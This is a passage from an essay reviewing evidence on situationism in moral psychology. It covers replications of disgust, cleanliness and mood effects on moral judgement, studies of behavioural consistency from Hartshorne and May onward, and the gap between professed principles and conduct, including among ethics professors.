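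That figure is an estimate that assumes lopsided results come from missing studies. Small studies might also find larger effects because their researchers use stronger smells or supervise people more closely. The unpublished studies are a useful check because they needed no such correction, and their results point the same way.

Even the estimate of 0.11 may be too high. A participant at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for putting her there, and her annoyance may make her moral judgements harsher. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, found that people with a hand in ice water made more severe judgements than people with a hand in imitation vomit. This suggests that general discomfort may sometimes cause effects that researchers had attributed to disgust. The distinction matters a great deal to theories of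 emotion but much less to situationism, because neither the discomfort nor the disgust is a good reason to judge someone more harshly.

The original researchers replied in Schnall, Haidt and colleagues' *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings Then Drew the Wrong Conclusions*. They proposed, as Ghelfi and colleagues report, that tastes and smells are especially powerful, and that disgust has more effect on people who are sensitive to their bodies or unaware of the link. Landy and Goodwin had found larger effects for tastes and smells, around 0.5 in one analysis. But the bitter drink experiment contributed heavily to that average, and that experiment's result has since shrunk to almost nothing. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* (Johnson, Wortman and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea about bodily sensitivity with 1,412 people and found no direct effect of disgust,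 and no sign that its effect depended on bodily sensitivity.

Disgust does not seem to affect conduct either. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2020) describes replications of three experiments in which disgust had reportedly made people behave less ethically. Disgust had no effect in the replications, which used 1,239 participants, three ways of causing disgust and three measures of behaviour.

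*People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* (2024) says it is unclear whether the effects of incidental disgust are replicable or even detectable. Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, calls the wider debate about disgust and morality unresolved. The large effects in the early experiments are no longer credible, but a very small effect would be hard to rule out. Landy and Goodwin calculate that an experiment needs about 2,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11.

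### Clean hands and lenient verdicts

If disgust made people harsher, feeling clean might make them more lenient. Schnall, Benton and Harvey tested this in 2008. Their first experiment used priming, which means exposing people to a cue to influence a later, unrelated response. Half of the participants unscrambled sentences containing words about cleanliness, and the rest unscrambled neutral ones. In the second experiment, everyone watched the toilet scene, and about half then washed their hands. Participants in both experiments judged six moral stories.

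Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014), in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, repeated both experiments with materials that Schnall supplied. They chose samples large enough to give a 99% chance of detecting effects of the original size. In the table, a positive effect means the clean group was more lenient, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Original | Repeat |
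|---|---|---|
| Words about cleanliness | 40 people, 0.60 (−0.04 to 1.23) | 208 people, 0.01 (−0.26 to 0.28) |
| Washing hands | 43 people, 0.85 (0.22 to 1.47) | 126 people, −0.01 (−0.36 to 0.34) |

The original evidence was weak. The overall result of the first experiment was not quite significant, and only one of its six stories, about a man who uses a kitten for sexual gratification, showed a significant difference.

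Schnall replied in *Clean Data* (2014) that the repeats were inconclusive because so many participants had chosen the most severe ratings that the scores had too little room to vary, which is known as a ceiling effect. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni disagreed in his post *There is no ceiling effect in Johnson, Cheung, & Donnellan (2014)*. Cleanliness was supposed to make people more lenient, and a person at the top of a scale is free to move down it. A ceiling could still hide a small shift, because someone who thinks an act is far worse than "extremely wrong" might soften a little and give the same rating. But it is hard to see how it could hide effects as large as the original ones in both experiments.

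In *Experience Registered Replication Project*, written for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Schnall also counted seven successful demonstrations that used identical methods. Two were her own original experiments, two came from Kimberly Daubman, and three were unpublished studies by Schnall and Oliver Genschow. An independent tally, FORRT's *With a Clean Conscience*, lists seven replications and counts three as failures, three as successes and one as mixed.

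Two of those successes need qualifying. One, with 60 participants, had an overall result that was not significant at the usual threshold (*p* = .08). In the other, *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?* (Huang, 2014) found the effect only among people who put little effort into their answers. FORRT's page on the study records two later attempts to repeat it, both of which failed.

Other researchers reported that cleanliness has the opposite effect. In 2010 Zhong, Strejcek and Sivanathan found that people who felt clean judged social issues more harshly, and they suggested that a clean person feels virtuous and looks down on others. Two of their experiments, with 323 and 136 participants, produced effect sizes of 0.20 and 0.37. In 2011 Helzer and Pizarro reported that people reminded of cleansing, for example by a nearby hand-sanitizer dispenser, described themselves as more conservative.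 In a laboratory experiment, such reminders also made people judge sexual behaviour more harshly. Bryan Burnham later tried twice to repeat the dispenser experiment and failed both times.

Zhong's team tried to reconcile the findings by proposing that a general sense of cleanliness makes people lenient, while a sense that one's own body is clean makes them harsh. But Schnall's participants became more lenient after washing their own hands. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan found no effect in either direction.

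Spike Lee and Norbert Schwarz offered a broader defence in 2021. They argued that cleaning is a way of separating oneself from something, so washing can weaken the influence of earlier experiences, good or bad, whether or not they involved morality. They regarded the wider literature on cleansing as fairly robust. Robert Ross and colleagues replied that publication bias and flexible analysis had inflated the average effects, and that preregistered replications had found no effect.

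Lee and Schwarz's theory could be right about other effects of washing and still give little support to this one. On their account, washing after the toilet scene makes people more lenient by weakening the influence of the disgust. If the disgust hardly influenced moral verdicts, washing had little influence to weaken.

### Comedy and the Ten Commandments

Valdesolo and DeSteno (2006), in *Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment*, tested the effect of a good mood. They showed 79 people five minutes of either *Saturday Night Live* or a documentary about a Spanish village. The participants then considered the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a large man into its path. Most people are averse to pushing him, and the researchers predicted that a good mood would offset some of that aversion.

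Of the 38 people who watched the documentary, 3 (8%) judged it appropriate to push the man to save five people, compared with 10 of the 41 (24%) who watched the comedy. The choice of clip made no difference to judgements of a version in which saving the five does not involve pushing anyone, which most people approve of.

The result was only just significant, and would have missed the usual threshold if one fewer person in the comedy group had approved of pushing. Even at face value, it suggests that the comedy changed the verdicts of at least 16% of people, while about three-quarters of those who watched it still thought pushing was wrong. The kind of pleasant feeling may also matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Strohminger and colleagues in which stand-up comedy and inspirational stories had different effects on moral judgement. Amusement might still affect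 judgements about difficult dilemmas, but the evidence is much weaker than the finding's fame suggests.

A moral reminder directs attention to reasons a person already has, so it is not an irrelevant factor in quite the same way. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely asked students to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school. The students then solved number puzzles for money, and some of them could cheat by exaggerating their scores. Among those who could cheat, students who had recalled the Commandments claimed on average 1.45 fewer solved puzzles than those who had recalled books, an effect size of 0.48.

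In 2018 Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published a registered replication, for which all the laboratories agreed on the method and analysis in advance. The main analysis covered 4,674 people in 19 laboratories. Those who could cheat claimed 0.11 *more* solved puzzles after recalling the Commandments, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A brief religious reminder therefore does not seem to make people noticeably more honest at this task, although this is little evidence about the effect of years of religious practice.

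### Order and wording

The effects of irrelevant features of the question itself have replicated much better than those of mood, disgust or cleanliness. In 2014 a project called Many Labs repeated Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, in which people choose differently depending on whether the options are described in terms of lives saved or deaths. Across 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants, the effect clearly appeared again, at about half its original size.

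The order of questions also affects moral judgement. In another trolley case, a bystander can save five people by pulling a switch that diverts the trolley towards one person. Most people approve of pulling the switch, but fewer do if they have just considered the man on the footbridge. Several teams have found such order effects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of the cases also affected the judgements of professional philosophers, many of whom have taught these cases for years. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that order sometimes substantially affected philosophers' judgements when it did not affect those of non-philosophers. In a study published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effects of order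 or wording. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion, or were experts on the very issue, were no less susceptible.

Both effects can be read more charitably. "200 people will be saved" might suggest that at least 200 will live, in which case the two descriptions of the disease programme are not quite equivalent. And a person who has just condemned pushing the man may hesitate over the switch because she wants to treat similar cases alike, which is a respectable aim. But the order in which she hears the cases is no reason to favour one verdict, and if she had begun with the switch, the same aim could have led her to the opposite conclusion.

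Bartels (2008) found a related effect of presentation. When people evaluated a harmful choice by itself, their approval depended partly on whether they endorsed moral rules. When they evaluated it alongside the alternative, their approval depended on the total amount of harm, but not on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Seeing the alternative can be a good reason to revise a judgement, so this is weaker evidence of irrational inconsistency than a pure order effect. But it shows that a person's answer to one question about a hard case may not reflect a settled principle.

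The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than philosophers once drew from these experiments. The way a moral problem is presented can change people's verdicts considerably, even those of experts, but a passing smell or clean hands probably change them very little. When people are evenly divided on a choice, an effect of 0.11 would change the answers of about one person in twenty. The wording effect in the Many Labs project was large enough to change the answers of about one in four.

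## Studies that follow the same people across situations

To measure consistency, researchers have to observe the same people in several situations. Most of the experiments on helping and moral judgement were not designed this way, but psychologists have run such studies since the 1920s.

People can be consistent in one sense even when the situation strongly affects their behaviour. In *Personality and Social Psychology*, Krahe distinguishes absolute consistency, behaving the same way whatever the situation, from relative consistency, keeping the same rank compared with other people. Suppose that Anna helps eight times out of ten in a quiet street and four times out of ten in a noisy one, while Ben helps four times out of ten in the quiet street and two in the noisy one. Neither is absolutely consistent, but Anna is more helpful than Ben in both streets. Hardly anyone believes in absolute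 consistency, so researchers usually test relative consistency by correlating people's behaviour in one situation with their behaviour in another.

### Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal, apparently with no risk of getting caught. Krahe puts the number of children at more than 10,000, while *An Aristotelian Critique of Situationism* puts it at over 8,000. In some tests, the children marked their own answers after the researchers had secretly recorded them. In another, they had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, so a very high score meant a child had peeped. Other tests gave them a chance to steal money at a party, during a game or in a classroom.

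In Hartshorne and May's tests of children's honesty, published in 1928, the correlations between tests ranged from −.003 to .312, according to Krahe, and later writers usually quote an average of about .23. If half of the children misbehave in each of two tests, a correlation of .23 means that about 62% of those who misbehave in the first also misbehave in the second, compared with about 38% of the others. The correlations would be higher if honesty were a strong global trait, because the children who cheated in one test would usually be the ones who stole in another. Hartshorne and May concluded that a child's honesty depended mainly on the situation.

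Children who had copied from an answer key were much more likely to do so again in a similar test, so their conduct was fairly stable. Situationists cite high stability combined with low consistency as evidence for local traits. Peels (2023), in *Vice Explanations for Conspiracism, Fundamentalism, and Extremism*, summarises the finding by saying that students cheated in some subjects, such as mathematics, but not in others, such as biology. That is a little misleading, because the tests had nothing to do with schoolwork and differed mainly in the setting and the way a child could cheat.

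In 1963 the psychologist Roger Burton reanalysed the results. Some of the tests were unreliable, meaning that a child might score quite differently if they took the same test again, and unreliable tests correlate weakly with everything. Burton kept the more reliable ones and found that a single common factor accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in the children's behaviour. He concluded that there was some general tendency towards honesty, but agreed with Hartshorne and May that children do not divide neatly into the honest and the dishonest. Two-fifths is close to the 36% that the largest common factor would account for if six tests all correlated with each other at exactly .23. Burton's reanalysis is therefore good evidence for a weak general trait, but little evidence for a strong one.

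### What low correlations leave open

Gordon Allport, a founder of the psychology of traits, had made two other objections in 1937. One was that Hartshorne and May had themselves decided which acts belonged together. In Krahe's example, a child might lie because she is afraid of punishment but leave a classmate's money alone because she has plenty of her own. Her behaviour follows a pattern, though it looks inconsistent to anyone who classes lying and stealing together as dishonesty. The objection is a fair reply to the claim that her behaviour is random, but it gives little support to the idea of global honesty, since an honest child would neither lie nor steal.

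Allport's other objection was that a correlation describes a group and can't show how consistent any one child is. Consider two hypothetical schools in which half of the children cheat on any given test. In the first school, 23% of the children are completely consistent (half of them always cheat and half never do), and the rest behave at random, with a 50% chance of cheating each time. In the second, half of the children cheat 74% of the time and the other half cheat 26% of the time. Any two tests would correlate at .23 in both schools. Researchers could tell the schools apart by following each child through nine tests, because about 23% of the children in the first school would do the same thing every time, compared with about 7% in the second.

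A low average correlation shows that completely consistent people, if there are any, are a minority, but it does not prove that everyone is inconsistent.

### Mischel's ceiling and the reply from averages

Hartshorne and May's results were part of the evidence behind Mischel's ceiling of about .30 for correlations between traits and behaviour. This ceiling does not imply that situations must be far more powerful than traits, as many readers inferred. In 1983 Funder and Ozer converted the results of several classic experiments, including Milgram's and the one with the seminary students, into correlations of about .36 to .42. These are not much higher than Mischel's ceiling, and small experiments like these tend to exaggerate effects.

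The psychologist Seymour Epstein replied differently in 1979, arguing that a single act is a poor measure of a trait. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate* compares the problem to measuring a distance by laying metre sticks end to end. Some gaps are too wide and some too narrow, but over a long distance the errors tend to cancel out. Similarly, a child might act more honestly in one test because she is tired of the game and less honestly in another because she badly wants to win, but these influences matter less when researchers add up many tests.

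The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of this benefit. If *k* tests correlate with each other at *r* on average, the reliability of their total is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Reliability here is the expected correlation between that total and the total of another *k* tests of the same sort. With nine tests and an average correlation of .23, it is 2.07 / 2.84, or about .73.

Readers can check this by hand. If every test is scaled to have a variance of 1, the covariance of two tests, which measures how far they vary together, equals their correlation. Two sets of nine tests form 81 pairs with one test from each set, and each pair contributes .23, so the covariance of the two totals is 18.63. The variance of each total is 9, one for each test, plus .23 for each of the 72 ordered pairs within the set, or 25.56. Dividing 18.63 by 25.56 gives the correlation between the totals, .73. Adding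 tests raises this correlation because the shared tendency contributes through the pairs, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tests.

Predicting a single new act is harder, as the right-hand column of this table shows.

| Tests in the total | Correlation with another total of the same length | Correlation with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .23 | .23 |
| 3 | .47 | .33 |
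| 9 | .73 | .41 |
| 25 | .88 | .45 |
| No limit | 1.00 | .48 |

Even if a researcher knew each child's average honesty exactly, predictions of the children's behaviour in a new test would correlate only .48 with what they did, because their behaviour also depends on features of that test that the other tests can't reveal.

This is why both sides can cite the same data. In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), William Fleeson concludes that both were right. Traits predict how people typically behave over long periods very well, but predict what they do at a given moment rather badly. Which kind of prediction matters depends on the purpose. A shop owner hiring a cashier for a year may care most about average behaviour, but a man who collapses in a doorway needs the next passer-by to be compassionate at that moment, however she behaves elsewhere.

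Averaging also improves predictions only for the kinds of situation observed. Mischel and Philip Peake reported in 1982 that friendly and conscientious behaviour was very stable when similar situations recurred but not very consistent across different ones. Dozens of observations of a student's punctuality at lectures might therefore predict her punctuality at later lectures very well but be of little use in predicting whether she returns library books on time. Mischel and Peake proposed that psychologists stop looking for cross-situational consistency, but Epstein, Funder and others disagreed.

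### Patterns in how people vary

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Mischel's complaint, in 1973, that many had misread his book as denying that people show any consistency. With Yuichi Shoda and others, he developed a model in which a personality consists of connected beliefs, desires, goals and plans, and each situation activates some of them. In this model, a person's behaviour can change with the situation while her personality stays the same.

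Their best-known evidence came from a summer camp for children with behavioural problems. Over six weeks, observers watched 53 children for an average of 167 hours each and recorded how they reacted when, for example, another child teased them or an adult warned them. One child might lash out when teased but accept an adult's warning calmly, while another might ignore teasing but become aggressive when warned. Both could have the same average level of aggression, so a researcher who looked only at averages would miss the difference.

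Mischel and Shoda called a pattern such as "if someone teases him, he lashes out" an *if-then behavioural signature*. To test whether the patterns were due to more than chance, they divided the observations of each child into two sets and compared them. The same patterns tended to appear in both sets, though the match was far from perfect.

In this model, the "if" is the situation as the person understands it. Someone who gets defensive about criticism may behave the same way at the office and at a bowling alley because he sees both as places where people criticise him. This partly supports Allport's complaint that researchers and children might classify situations differently. But almost any behaviour looks orderly if an observer can choose the categories afterwards, so a signature is informative only if it predicts new behaviour.

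Some philosophers have used the model to defend virtue, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Harman and Doris could accept much of it and still deny that most people have the traditional virtues. A reliable signature need not be virtuous, since a boy who hits everyone who teases him has one. The psychologist John Johnson complained that the model merely renames desires, beliefs and abilities that common sense already recognises. He may be right about its vocabulary, but common sense alone could not have shown that the children's patterns recurred.

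In studies published in 2001, Fleeson asked people several times a day how they were behaving at that moment. The typical person showed nearly every level of every trait, acting like an introvert on some occasions and an extravert on others. Yet the differences between people's averages were extremely stable. Fleeson concluded that a trait is best understood as a distribution of momentary states, with a centre and a spread.

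Suppose two colleagues' frankness is rated on a seven-point scale. One averages 5 and the other 4, and both typically vary by about 1.5 points around their average. If they are compared on one randomly chosen occasion each, the less frank colleague will score higher about a third of the time, but this will almost never happen if their averages over 50 occasions are compared.

Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme later developed this into *whole trait theory*, which also explains the states through factors such as a person's goals and how she interprets the situation. The theory combines stable differences between people with the kind of process Mischel described. For moral traits, however, the average can leave out what matters most. Someone who is kind on 999 days and tortures a stranger on the thousandth is very kind on average, but few people would call him compassionate.

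### Moral behaviour in particular

Much of this research was about traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness, and there is less evidence on how moral conduct varies within a person. In 2016, Kathryn Bollich, Doris and colleagues published one of the few studies of everyday moral behaviour. They had 186 people wear a device that recorded short snippets of sound over one or two weekends, then listened for behaviour such as expressing sympathy or gratitude. This method misses kind acts that nobody mentions. People differed in how often they did the things recorded, and the differences were about as stable as differences in their use of prepositions and articles. This is evidence of stable moral habits in ordinary life, but it does not show that a person who often expresses sympathy will also be generous or brave.

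Much more research connects personality questionnaires with choices in economic games, where people can share money or keep it. In *Personality and prosocial behavior*, Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 3,523 effects from 770 studies of 51 traits and six games. The average correlations between traits and prosocial behaviour ranged from −.18 to .26, so even the strongest was below Mischel's ceiling.

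Most of the traits that predicted behaviour were relevant to something the game allowed people to do, most prominently to exploit someone else. A trait like greed cannot affect how people treat each other when nobody can gain by treating anyone badly. This suggests that the correlation between a trait and prosocial behaviour depends on how much the situation lets people act on the trait, so it is a mistake to look for one fixed correlation.

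It also depends on how well the questionnaire matches the behaviour. In the spilled-pencils experiment, Lefevor and Fowers also measured agreeableness, which is a broader trait than kindness and did not predict helping.

The most relevant questionnaire for dishonesty measures Honesty-Humility, a trait that includes sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed. *The correlation of honesty-humility and learning goals with academic cheating* describes it as apparently the key trait for predicting dishonesty, with low scorers cheating more. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* reports an exception, an experiment in which 75% of participants cheated and the cheats did not differ significantly from the others in Honesty-Humility. The paper attributes this to a temptation strong enough to outweigh differences in personality. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a quarter of participants resisted.

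Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024), in *How often do you cheat?*, came closer to Hartshorne and May's method by giving the same people several chances to cheat. They paid 63 students according to how well the students said they had done at three tasks: spotting differences between pictures, throwing at a target and a test of strength. To detect exaggeration, they included some pairs of pictures with no differences and recorded the other two tasks with a hidden camera. Eight students (13%) were honest in all three tasks, ten (16%) exaggerated in all three, and the other 45 exaggerated in one or two.

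Leisge and colleagues concluded that the amount of dishonesty was relatively stable across the tasks. But they inferred this from not finding significant variation within each person in a small sample. The counts are evidence against stability. If every student had decided independently in each task, at the reported rates of cheating, about 9% would have been honest throughout and 16% dishonest throughout, which is close to what happened.

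The study can't settle the matter because its published counts don't match. The results by task add up to 103 cases of cheating, but the results by student add up to 92. Exaggerating by one successful throw or one second also counted as dishonest, so some of the "cheats" may have lost count. If the counts by student are right, the average correlation between tasks was only about .05. With 63 students, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about .2, so these students may have been even less consistent than the schoolchildren of the 1920s.

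## Comparisons of what people profess with what they do

People can behave consistently across situations and still fall short of the standards they profess. To test whether they do, researchers record what people think is right, or what they expect to do, and then observe them when following through means giving up money, time or comfort. The sacrifice matters because almost anyone can live up to a principle that requires none. Some of Darley and Batson's seminary students passed a sick man on their way to speak about the Good Samaritan, but they are not a clean example because nobody had asked them beforehand whether they ought to stop.

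Some studies compare what people say with what the same people later choose. Others ask one group what they would do and observe what a different group does, which is easier but cannot show that any individual acted against what they had said.

### Paying to spare someone pain

In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each and told them that another volunteer was about to receive 20 painful electric shocks. Participants could pay up to £1 to weaken each shock, and the full £1 cancelled it. At the end they could multiply whatever they had left by a random number up to ten, for a maximum of £200. They had met the other volunteer, who was really working for the experimenters, and after each decision they watched what they thought was live video of the volunteer's hand.

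All 20 participants kept some of the money, £12.52 on average. Another 26 people, who only read a description of the situation, said they would keep £1.53 on average. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% had predicted that participants would be kinder when the shocks were real.

This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the two groups answered different questions. The people who read the description chose between keeping the £20 and spending it to stop all the shocks. The published average and spread match two of them keeping all the money and the other 24 keeping none. The people facing real shocks made 20 decisions and could compromise each time, for example by paying 40p. Some of the readers might have compromised too if they could have.

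FeldmanHall's team then tested more detailed imaginary versions of the choice. The more realistic the version, the more money people said they would keep. In the most realistic one, 15 people met the other volunteer, felt a sample shock and made all 20 decisions, knowing that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. They kept almost exactly as much as the people who had faced the real choice. With so few participants, a true difference of a few pounds is still possible, but the result suggests that a short description does not lead people to imagine the temptation.

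### Shocking one mouse to spare five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a version of the trolley problem. Each of 192 students saw two cages connected to a shock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. They had 20 seconds before the five mice would supposedly receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, and they could press a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students read about the same choice and said what they would do.

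Thirty-four percent of the students who read about the choice said they would not press the button, while 16% of those in front of the cages did not press it. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 18% of people would act differently from how they say they would.

The students in the laboratory had also judged ten imaginary dilemmas one or two weeks earlier. Those more willing to sacrifice one to save many were less troubled by their decision about the mice, but they were not significantly more likely to press the button. Bostyn's team concluded that imaginary dilemmas do little to predict behaviour, which is stronger than the results support. In the group that only read about the mice, each extra point of approval on a five-point scale roughly doubled the odds of choosing to press. In the laboratory, each point raised the odds by about a third, but the published figures are consistent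 with anything from a fall of a third to almost a tripling. Replying to critics in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the difference between the two groups was not significant and that the study was too small to test that difference properly.

Many students also doubted the set-up. When the experimenters asked how sure they had been that no shock would follow, the average answer was 55%. Hindsight may have raised this figure, because the students answered after no shock had come. Leaving out the 12 who claimed to have been certain did not change the results.

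### Flipping a coin and ignoring it

The psychologist Daniel Batson, who had worked on the seminary experiment, later studied people who want to seem fair. *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), by Batson, Kobrynowicz and colleagues, reports experiments in which participants divided two tasks, one with a reward and one dull, between themselves and another person. In the first experiment, 16 of 20 people took the rewarded task, and only one said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do.

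In the second, the experimenters suggested flipping a coin. Ten of the 20 participants did, and nine of them took the better task. A fair coin would favour at least nine people out of ten only about 1% of the time. About five should have lost the flip, so probably about four ignored the result or found a way round it.

Batson called this *moral hypocrisy*, a desire to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices of being moral. Part of the evidence is that people who took the better task after flipping the coin rated their decision as more moral than did people who took it without flipping. Batson, Thompson and Chen, in *Moral hypocrisy*, found no support for the idea that these ratings were higher because some people had won the flip honestly, or for the idea that people cheated because they weren't thinking enough about social standards of fairness.

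People might also want to appear moral to themselves. They could do this by misperceiving their behaviour as fair or by avoiding comparing it with their standards. Batson, Thompson and colleagues considered both in *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999) and found evidence that the second was important. A more forgiving possibility is that people flip the coin sincerely, hoping to win with a clear conscience, and look for excuses only when they lose.

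*Moral masquerades* (Batson, 2008) reports little evidence of moral integrity, meaning a desire actually to be moral. That is a broad conclusion to draw from experiments in which small groups shared out minor tasks. Even in the first experiment, four of the 20 people gave the better task to someone else.

### Ethics professors

If reflection closes the gap between principle and conduct, that gap should be unusually small in ethics professors. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments at universities in five US states. They asked the professors about their moral opinions first and their behaviour afterwards. They also checked public voting records and sent the professors up to three emails that appeared to come from students. The table gives the main results from their 2011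 draft, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think regularly eating mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Say they ate mammal meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Say they eat no mammal meat | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Think giving 10% of income to charity is good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Share of income that donors say they gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
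| Think regular voting is good | 90% | 85% | 89% |
| Votes per year in public records | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Think failing to answer students consistently is bad | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Replies to the three emails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Schwitzgebel and Rust concluded that ethicists behave no better than other professors. The evidence is clearest for voting and emails, where they measured conduct directly. Ethicists were about as likely as other professors to have eaten meat the previous evening, but twice as likely as professors outside philosophy to say they ate no meat at all. Ethicists who thought eating meat was bad were less likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal (27%, compared with 52% of other ethicists).

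Ethicists set a higher standard for charity than the other two groups but did not give noticeably more. Among those who thought a typical professor should give something, ethicists suggested an average of 5.9% of income and the other two groups 4.8%. Schwitzgebel and Rust also promised half of the professors a $10 donation to charity for a completed survey. Ethicists responded at the same rate, 59%, with or without the offer.

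Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every student and received all three emails, only 31% answered all three. Professors who thought it was bad not to answer replied to 63% of the emails, and those who didn't think so replied to 61%.

Across all the issues, opinions and behaviour correlated at about .2 in each group, so ethicists were no more likely than their colleagues to act in line with their opinions. The exception was voting, where ethicists' opinions correlated with their voting records at .36, compared with .01 for professors outside philosophy. But ethicists did not vote any more often, so they may have adjusted their opinions to fit their habits. Agreement between words and conduct therefore does not always show that principles are guiding behaviour.

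The survey cannot show how studying ethics affects people, because people choose their own careers. Ethicists might have behaved worse than average if they had studied something else. Many of the answers about behaviour were self-reports, which Schwitzgebel and Rust checked for exaggeration by asking about both a general habit and a recent instance. Of the professors who said they ate meat at one meal a week, 21% reported eating it the previous evening, although the figure should have been no more than about 14%, or one in seven.

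Schoenegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on most issues, and on some they held more lenient views than their colleagues. However, the German-speaking ethicists condemned eating meat more strongly and also reported eating less of it.

### A class that changed what students bought

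Experiments that assign students to study ethics avoid the problem that people who choose to study it may differ from those who don't. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a related video and attended a 50-minute discussion. The researchers had campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students and compared those from before and after the class.

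Afterwards, according to UC Riverside (2020), 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the others. Meat's share of spending fell from 52% to 45% among the students who had studied meat, but did not fall among those who had studied charity. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports no sign that the meat group returned to old habits during the two months of monitoring.

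The fall in meat spending is larger than it looks, because the extra 14% of students who now thought factory-farmed meat was unethical could have caused it alone only by cutting meat from 52% of their spending to about 2%. Many students probably cut back a little, including some who had already agreed and some who still disagreed.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, found a similar effect with 730 students, half of whom also watched a video with footage of factory farms. The results show that a class can change conduct, at least for a while, but argument alone may not have caused the change, because the students also discussed the question with their classmates. The results also conflict with the findings about ethicists less than they seem to. Meat is the issue on which the German-speaking ethicists behaved differently too, and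 people can act on a conclusion about meat at their next meal, which is not true of most moral conclusions.

### Four explanations of the gap

Suppose a man says that people ought to give up £20 to spare a stranger painful electric shocks, and then keeps the money when the choice is real. He may have said what sounded good without believing it. He may be weak-willed, still believing that he ought to pay but wanting the money more. He may be deceiving himself, perhaps by deciding that the shocks can't hurt very much. Or he may have answered honestly, but the question didn't lead him to imagine the real situation properly.

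The experiments only partly separate the possible explanations for the gap between what people profess and what they do. In the most realistic imaginary version of FeldmanHall's experiment, people could have made themselves look generous without giving up any money, yet they said they would keep it. That counts against insincerity as the main cause of the gap. But nobody asked them whether keeping the money was right, so they may have predicted their own weakness more accurately. In Batson's first experiment, most of the people who took the better task did not say that taking it was moral, which fits weakness of will, or not caring very much. The coin flippers' favourable view of themselves fits self-deception better.

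A better design would follow the same people throughout. Researchers would first ask what is right in such a case, with half the participants answering in a way that nobody could trace to them. Everyone would then face the real choice. Finally, each participant would give an untraceable verdict on their own decision and on a stranger who had made the same one. The explanations predict different results for people who keep the money:

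| Explanation | Does secrecy change the first answer? | Verdict on self | Verdict on the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Yes | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Weakness of will | No | Wrong | Wrong |
| Self-deception | No | Acceptable | Wrong |
| Question failed to evoke the situation | No | Acceptable | Acceptable |

Another group could answer the first question after a realistic rehearsal. If the original question had failed to evoke the situation, this group's advance answers should differ from those given without a rehearsal. The method would be imperfect because someone deceiving himself might excuse the stranger too, to protect his own excuse. People may also have several of these failings at once, and researchers would need far more than 20 participants.

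### When a gap is not a failing

An imagined choice can differ from a real one in ways that matter morally. People who faced FeldmanHall's real choice knew that the other volunteer had signed a consent form. They had felt a mild shock themselves, which they rated at about 3 out of 10 for pain, so someone who had imagined agony could reasonably change their mind. Real money also mattered more than imaginary money to a student with rent to pay. Even the setting of an imaginary case can change people's judgements. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, found that the effect of the agent's role on people's judgements reversed when they moved a trolley problem to a more familiar context.

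People's conduct is not always worse than what they profess. Nobody stood to gain by shocking the single mouse, yet students in front of the cages were more willing to do it than students who only imagined the choice, perhaps because the five mice had become real to them. That was an improvement only if it is right to harm one to spare five. A landlord who says he would evict anyone two months behind with the rent, but lets a family stay after meeting them, also fails to act on his stated principles, but it is hard to wish he had evicted them for the sake of consistency.

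This defence works only when the real situation gives someone a reason they had overlooked. It hardly helps people who chose to let a coin decide and then overruled it, since they knew from the start that they might lose. It also hardly helps a professor who thinks teachers should answer students' emails, says she answers them all, and ignores two out of three. The exception would be if she was counting only students whose names she recognised, as some respondents later suggested.

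## The argument against virtue ethics and the replies that dispute the evidence

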